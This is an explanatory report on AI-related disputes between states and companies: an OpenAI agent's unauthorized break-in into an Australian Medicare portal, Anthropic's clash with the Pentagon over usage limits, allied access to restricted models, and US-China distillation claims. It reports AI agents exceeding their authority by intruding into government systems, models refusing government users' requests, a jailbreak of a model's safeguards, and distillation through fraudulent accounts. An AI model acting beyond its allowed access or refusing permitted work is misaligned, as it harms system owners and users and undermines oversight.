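An AI agent has no legal standing, so a lawyer would first ask whether its acts can be attributed to OpenAI, and then whether OpenAI's acts can be attributed to the United States. The first attribution is plausible, since OpenAI built the model, gave it the task and ran it. The second almost certainly fails, because a state is not responsible for a company's acts merely because the company has its nationality.

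The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company is exercising governmental powers the state has given it, if it is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because there was no proof that the country had effective control of the operations in which they committed those abuses.

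Adoption mattered in at least one famous case, the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in 1979. The court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act, but it did treat the occupation as Iran's act once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it.

In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI was training and testing its own model for its own purposes. No American official directed the search for spending on skin medicines in Victoria, and the US government did not endorse the result. The answer could be different if an intelligence agency directed a company's agents at a foreign network, or if a government defended a break-in afterwards and refused to let it stop.

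A state can also be at fault for failing to act. The tribunal in the *Alabama* case held Britain liable on this basis for ships that private firms had built. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned them. This duty to warn depends on knowledge, and OpenAI itself did not know what its model had done until August, so the parallel with late notice is weak. The argument could become stronger if break-ins by companies' agents recur, because a government that has read about many of them and done nothing will find it harder to plead ignorance of the next.

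Even then, Australia would face two more obstacles. States disagree about whether this duty of care binds them in cyberspace and whether a minor intrusion into a government server violates sovereignty. Australia also could not take the case to the court without American consent.

### Promises and new laws

OpenAI's apology came with commitments. The company had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, where models now read stored copies of web pages, and it said its current monitoring would have caught the intrusion and alerted staff. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, it promised technical help for the four agencies and money for Australian cyber defenses from a US$1 billion global fund. At the October hearing, Kwon said OpenAI would immediately notify those affected by a breach,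 was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting. Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* reported that Albanese called the company constructive and open after the apology.

These promises are voluntary, as they were with Hugging Face, but Australia can legislate. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. It plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offense for developers whose models cause harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would then no longer have to show that anyone intended the break-in, which is the main difficulty with the present law. The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in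 2027.

OpenAI found and reported this break-in, which Australia might otherwise never have known about. If a report leads straight to prosecution, the next company has a reason to search its old logs less carefully. The government seems to have recognized this, since companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government has not yet said how soon they must report.

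The closest thing to a third party is a task force that OpenAI promised to set up in Australia. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that it will include independent experts and recommend better cybersecurity and coordination. It will not investigate the breach or settle any dispute between the parties. Australia's AI Safety Institute is due to carry out independent assessments of models under the new rules. The institute is independent of the companies, but it belongs to a government department and took part in the government's own review of the breach.

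A neutral expert with access to OpenAI's logs could have cleared up the contradiction over the credentials and established what the agents did at the other three sites. The Permanent Court of Arbitration could have hosted such an inquiry. But the government had little reason to want a confidential process, because Albanese was in New York to argue for international rules on AI and the breach was his best example.

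## Anthropic and the Pentagon: terms of use for a military customer

From December 2025 to March 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to agree on what the military could do with Claude. They failed, and the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic went to two courts and won in one. The parties negotiated directly, largely by email, until the lawyers took over, although they could have hired a private mediator.

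### Two forbidden uses

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

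That fall the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It argued that restricting surveillance to what is "lawful" was too weak a limit, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented both limits as judgments about how the models behave and said he was not second-guessing military operations. But the company also said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose, which is harder to bargain over.

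The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, it says mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also raised a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for the company to respond.

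Mistrust deepened after an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but defense officials had begun to ask whether they could depend on Claude.

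### From drafts to an ultimatum

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. The tone was respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

Both sides were hardening their positions in public. On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies. News reports about the talks followed, and the two negotiators complained to each other about the publicity.

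On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

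Amodei answered publicly on Thursday that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his order.

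The two sides were still negotiating when, on March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo describing Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose technology posed an unacceptable risk. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. On March 5 he announced on X that there was no active negotiation, and on March 9 Anthropic sued.

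### Was a settlement possible?

There was probably a bargaining range in early March, at least on the wording. Michael's email is the best evidence, since he had little reason to flatter Anthropic in private. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed they had been very close to a deal. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once it had punished Anthropic in public.

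A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use. Even on those terms, the two sides could have written "all lawful uses" into the contract and added an annex specifying which kinds of surveillance the law forbids and what tests a weapon must pass before it fires on its own. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about Claude's abilities at the time, so the parties could also have agreed to revisit it with each new model. The surveillance clause would have been harder to agree on, because Anthropic thought surveillance law itself was inadequate.

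Both sides also had a lot to lose. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. The Pentagon had other suppliers, but Axios's sources thought those suppliers would need months to match Claude, which the military was using in its war with Iran. Hegseth had given his department up to six months to replace it.

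If only money had mattered, Anthropic would presumably have given in. A threat normally widens the bargaining range because it makes refusal worse for the other side. This one also made agreement worse. Anthropic had told its staff, its customers and the public that it would not move, and giving in to an ultimatum would have suggested that its other limits were negotiable too. Hegseth had a similar problem. Once he had made the clause compulsory in all AI contracts, an exception for Anthropic would have invited requests from every other supplier, and OpenAI's agreement made an exception less necessary.

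A threat also works only if giving in removes it. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the terms on February 27. The government had plainly promised in its ultimatum that accepting would avert them, and its lawyers may have improvised the later argument. But if their account is right, Anthropic had nothing to gain by accepting.

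It is less clear why the talks ended after the March 4 email. One possible reason is that The Information published a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff that day, in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. A mediator could not have stopped the leak. But in its own memo, the Pentagon lists Anthropic's use of the negotiations for public relations among its main grievances. Any mediator would have asked at the start for an agreement to keep the talks confidential, which might have removed much of that grievance.

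Axios suggested Brad Gerstner as a possible go-between but did not report that he had acted as one. His firm invests in Anthropic, and he advises Amodei. He also helped design Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children, and Axios suggested that Anthropic might donate to them as part of a deal. Gerstner would have had access to both sides and a possible donation to add to the deal. He would not have been independent, although that might not have mattered for good offices.

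### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had signed two designations on the same day under different laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the broader law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Challenges to the other designation and to the announcements of February 27 went to a trial court in California.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
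| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
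| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

Lin held that the narrower law is aimed at covert sabotage and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic won on every claim except that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, though it did not win against every agency it had sued.

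Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating how the product works. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but said the law does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the law's procedures for hearing a company before excluding it, but held that this did not change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

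Henderson thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company openly building safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

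The wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Both looked at the same events. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They differed partly because Lin also reviewed the announcements of February 27, which are full of remarks about Anthropic's ideology and arrogance, and a ban that reached far beyond the military. The Washington court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to see as a purchasing decision. Even so, the two findings about motive are hard to reconcile.

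Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that, in practice, the Pentagon needed only one favorable ruling. It can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Eight months after the designation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

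On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

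### What a judgment leaves open

Winning in both courts would not have given Anthropic a contract. In her preliminary order in March, Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. The courts could decide whether the government had broken the law when it designated the company, but they could not write terms that both sides could work under, such as a definition of mass surveillance or a way to get an urgent exception in the middle of the night.

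The judges in Washington were reluctant to get involved in such questions. In April they refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military gets AI during a war, MeriTalk reported.

Neither court tested Claude. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this and then dropped the claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could have cleared up this misunderstanding if anyone had asked it before the designation.

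That would not have settled everything, because the majority in Washington relied on a different risk, that Anthropic might train its limits into the model, so that a defense system running on Claude could "fail to engage". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court noted Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. But one known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In California the evidence was that the two limits on military use were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

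A few engineers with security clearances could have checked whether the military version refuses lawful military tasks. An expert whom both sides trusted might have confirmed or removed the Pentagon's fear before anyone had to go to court. The parties would have needed to repeat the test for every new model, because results from one version don't reliably predict how the next will behave.

The rulings also affect future negotiations. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the Pentagon may treat any limits that an AI company trains into its model as a security risk, even if the company describes them openly. Anthropic's rivals now have less reason to ask for limits, and Anthropic would resume negotiations in a weaker position than it had in February.

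### The case against mediating military command

Some would say the Pentagon was right not to involve a third party. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. The majority in Washington similarly wrote that balancing the risks is up to the president and the secretary. A mediator would be one more unelected person with a say, and if a government accepts mediation with one supplier, others may ask for it too.

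This is a good argument against letting anyone outside the government decide what happens during an operation, and it counts heavily against Anthropic's idea of exceptions by phone. It is a weaker argument against mediation before a contract is signed, because the Pentagon could have walked away from such talks at any point. American agencies, including the Pentagon, already use mediation in ordinary contract disputes. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the business, and Anthropic had in effect offered to do so when it proposed to help the Pentagon replace Claude.

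The more practical difficulty is finding a mediator. That person would need a security clearance, enough technical knowledge to understand how training affects what a model refuses, and the confidence of both Hegseth and Amodei, whose relations Axios portrayed as poor. Leon Panetta, who has run both the Pentagon and the CIA, might once have been a candidate. But *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that he has since urged the full court to rehear Anthropic's case, so the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept him now.

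## Europe, Britain and Washington: who may use or test the strongest models

In 2026 the European Union and Britain each wanted access to American AI models that Washington was reluctant to share. Such a dispute involves three parties: the company that holds the model, the home government that controls exports, and the ally that wants to use or test the model. The ally needs the consent of both the company and the government, but it can put much more pressure on the company. No mediator took part in either dispute.

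### Europe asks for Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic gave about forty partners, including Apple and Microsoft, access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a program named Project Glasswing. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not want to release it to everyone. Anthropic says it used the model to find more than 10,000 critical flaws in a few weeks, according to Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données*.

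European finance ministers wanted banks to check their own systems with the model before an attacker did. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted access to understand how dangerous the model was. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported that, outside the United States, only Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was known to have had access.

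In May OpenAI offered the Commission its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on its own initiative. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, contrasted this with Anthropic, which had met the Commission four or five times without the talks leading to access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, he would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for Anthropic's Mythos. But IAPP reported his warning that once the Commission's new powers began in August, it would make sure to get access "if needed".

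Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before giving a foreign government access, according to Quartz. White House officials had recently rejected its plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organizations, citing security (Miami Herald, *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*). People familiar with the talks said the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments because it wanted to stay ahead in AI (Investor.bg, *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, citing CNBC). When Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press Anthropic in person, they therefore needed Washington's approval as well as the company's.

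The visit led to an offer that weekend, when Anthropic told the Commission it was willing to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos. The terms were not settled, and Europe had its own security concern: an agency that checks its software with Anthropic's model might reveal to Anthropic what the software contains and where it is weak. When Washington intervened, the two sides were still discussing how much the company would be able to see.

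### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

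The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak only unlocked routine defensive work. It tested several older, weaker models and found that all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could easily have checked it before sending the letter.

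Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after that. They trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the order looks hasty. The administration says it acted because Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

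Besides making the repair, Anthropic promised to give the US government expanded early access to its strongest models, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 only to a set of American organizations.

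The allies had little influence on any of this. Regnier had said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, raised the ban with the Trump administration, and a senior EU policymaker discussed it in Washington in the week of June 22 (PYMNTS, *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, 2026). On July 1 the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to any access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026), although some reports at the time described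 ENISA as having lost access it already had.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that, even without formal controls, Anthropic and OpenAI now needed Washington's approval for the partners they gave their restricted models to. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but the story's sources disputed that.

ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, the Commission confirmed in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not get. Anthropic had replaced its best model twice during the five months of talks.

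### Washington's doubtful legal power

Lutnick's order had a weak legal basis. Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if it happens on American soil. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view from the order's on remote access to software.

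An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, but Anthropic, already in court with the Pentagon, complied and negotiated. Doubts about the order's legal basis are therefore of limited use to allies, because a company that depends on its government's goodwill has good reason to obey even an order it could probably defeat in court. The model may also be out of date by the time a judge rules.

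### What Brussels can demand

Europe's strongest tool is the AI Act. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to enforce it, through its AI Office, against providers of general-purpose AI models.

The office can escalate in steps. It usually begins with technical talks with the company, which the European Commission describes as its first tool of choice. It can then formally request information, and a company risks a fine just for refusing to answer, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act and order the company to provide access. Under the rules on EUR-Lex, the order must set a deadline and specify the technical means, and it may set a minimum speed for the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes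 that independent evaluators can get access to source code. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a risk, or restrict sales of the model in the EU.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

So far the Commission has used only the early steps, and it has evidently not yet ordered anyone to hand over a model. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, some of which covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents, and sent both more questions on November 6. In early December Bloomberg's sources said that the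 Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, but a spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers began, and the threat of their use may have helped. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and the powers fit Europe's original request poorly because they let the Commission evaluate a model but would not have helped a bank search its own systems for flaws.

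Anthropic could also have argued that it did not offer Mythos 5 on the European market. The Commission had a fairly good answer, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model and was on sale there. Its case is weaker for models that no one sells yet. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the office would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission has no right to the early look at unreleased models that Britain gets by agreement.

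A European order could also have conflicted with an American one. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 while Lutnick's license requirement was in force, Anthropic would have had to break one side's rules or persuade one of them to back down. The threat of a European fine gives a company a reason to lobby Washington, but the company still can't grant access without American permission.

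Restricting sales would hurt both sides. Anthropic has a lot to lose, since it says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). European companies have few good alternatives to American models, and a ban would take away the tools they complained about losing in June.

### Britain loses its place and gets it back

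Britain had a testing institute that companies found useful, but no comparable law it could use as a threat. The institute had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before its release, and a 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provided for joint tests and shared access to models, according to the AI Security Institute.

In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. The administration reasoned that the United States should check the models first because their developers are American, and the companies did not object (Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026)).

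It is unclear when the request took effect. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped the institute from reviewing Mythos 5.1 because of the request. But Bloomberg reported on September 10, about two weeks before news of the request came out, that the institute did not have that version. Either Washington made the request earlier than some accounts suggest, or Anthropic at first held the model back for its own reasons.

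The Telegraph reported on October 11 that Washington had reversed its request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave the best confirmation the next day, when he announced in a speech that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before their release. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, quotes him as "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation. He was less sure how long this would last, and said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

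Neither government appears to have published any terms, so it is unclear how early British testers will get each model, whether they can test it without its safeguards, or whether Washington asked for anything in return. American companies can now share models early without defying the administration, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. American agencies may still see the models first, because Anthropic has promised them expanded early access.

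The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers and technology executives had talked. The king is Britain's head of state and hardly a third party, so the summit was only a little like good offices. It probably helped that Washington had made an informal request, which it could drop without withdrawing a published order or admitting a mistake. Britain was also asking for much less than in June, when it had wanted the whole country exempted from the ban.

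### How much risk one more user adds

Washington's case for limiting access rests on security. A model that can write working attacks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each organization with access gives spies and thieves another possible way in. By June, unauthorized people had reportedly gained access to restricted models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would protect a model, Regnier gave no specifics.

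Suppose each organization with access has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With forty organizations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. Adding ENISA raises it by less than one percentage point, while adding forty more organizations raises it to about 55 percent. The real figures are unknown, and a careless agency would add more risk than a careful one. But the risk of leaks is a much stronger argument against a large expansion, like the one the White House blocked in the spring, than against admitting one agency or one testing institute.

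It is an even weaker defense of the June order. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the license requirement to every foreigner in the world. The head of the export control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

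The allies argue that they and the Americans run much of the same software, so ENISA also protects American companies when it finds and reports a flaw. They have little time to find such flaws. In his June Council on Foreign Relations article, Matthew Ferren cited estimates that Chinese models were three to eight months behind. He wanted defenders to have the best tools before those models caught up, even if some attackers got those tools too.

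The allies also warn that unreliable access will drive them to build their own models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians in France, Finland and Germany called for this after the June order. The threat is credible in the long run, but it gave Europe little leverage in June because a European model as good as Mythos would take years to build, if anyone managed it at all.

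### Partial access

These positions leave room for several compromises in which the ally gets something less than the model itself, or gets it later.

| Compromise | Can the ally judge the model's dangers? | Can it repair its own systems? | Possible under the June 12 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Yes, when its turn comes | Yes, when its turn comes | Only with a license or exemption |
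| Tests on the developer's premises | Yes | Only by bringing its software along | Only with a license or exemption |
| Findings without the model | Only if it trusts the tester | Partly | Probably |
| Review by the home government first | Yes, after a delay | Yes, if the access includes use | Only with a license or exemption |

ENISA ended up with staged access, since it received Mythos 5 when a newer version already existed. This suits Washington, which keeps its lead, but is less useful to Europe, because attackers may get something better than Europe has. The supplier's government can also withdraw access, as Lutnick's letter of June 26 made clear. An agreement could reduce that uncertainty by requiring notice and reasons before anyone cuts off an ally.

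Letting foreign experts test a model at the developer's offices makes theft harder. The outside assessors who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in showed that such visits can work. This arrangement suits evaluation much better than repair, since few banks would want to bring their private code to San Francisco. The June order would still have applied, because it covered foreigners inside the United States.

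Sharing findings avoids the risk of exporting the model. Britain's AI Security Institute says it agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Anthropic could give ENISA a list of the flaws that Mythos finds in software Europeans use, and ENISA could report flaws in American products to Washington. This would bring much of the defensive benefit but miss flaws in private systems that Mythos has never examined.

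Regulators also depend on what companies know and choose to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Virkkunen complained in November that she still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

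It is reasonable for the home government to review a new model first, as Washington wanted in September, provided the review has a deadline. If American testers had, say, two weeks with a model before British testers received it, Washington could catch a serious weakness in the safeguards and Britain would lose little. Without a deadline, Washington could block British testing indefinitely. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about nine weeks, so a review that lasted much longer than that could leave British testers with a model that its developer had already replaced.

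## The United States and China over distillation

American AI companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a huge scale by buying answers through false accounts and training on them. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

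The two governments have since taken up the quarrel and dealt with each other directly. There is no public sign of a third party.

### What a paid interface records

A provider can see its customers' accounts, payments and network addresses, the prompts they send and the answers they receive, but not what they do with the answers afterwards. Its evidence that a customer trained a model on those answers is therefore circumstantial, and an accused company can contest every piece of it.

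Anthropic's best evidence comes from the accounts, some of which shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Technical details attached to the requests pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese buyers go through resellers, which makes the requests harder to trace. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An accused company can say that an account belonged to somebody else, or that its researchers were only trying out a rival's product.

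Heavy use can be hard to interpret. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges, made through some 3,500 accounts between May and July. That comes to about 43,000 exchanges per account, or 470 a day, which is too many for a person to type, but a program that writes code or sorts documents might well send them. The wording of the requests is stronger evidence of distillation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that all these accounts used the same fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning, and an ordinary business would have little use for that.

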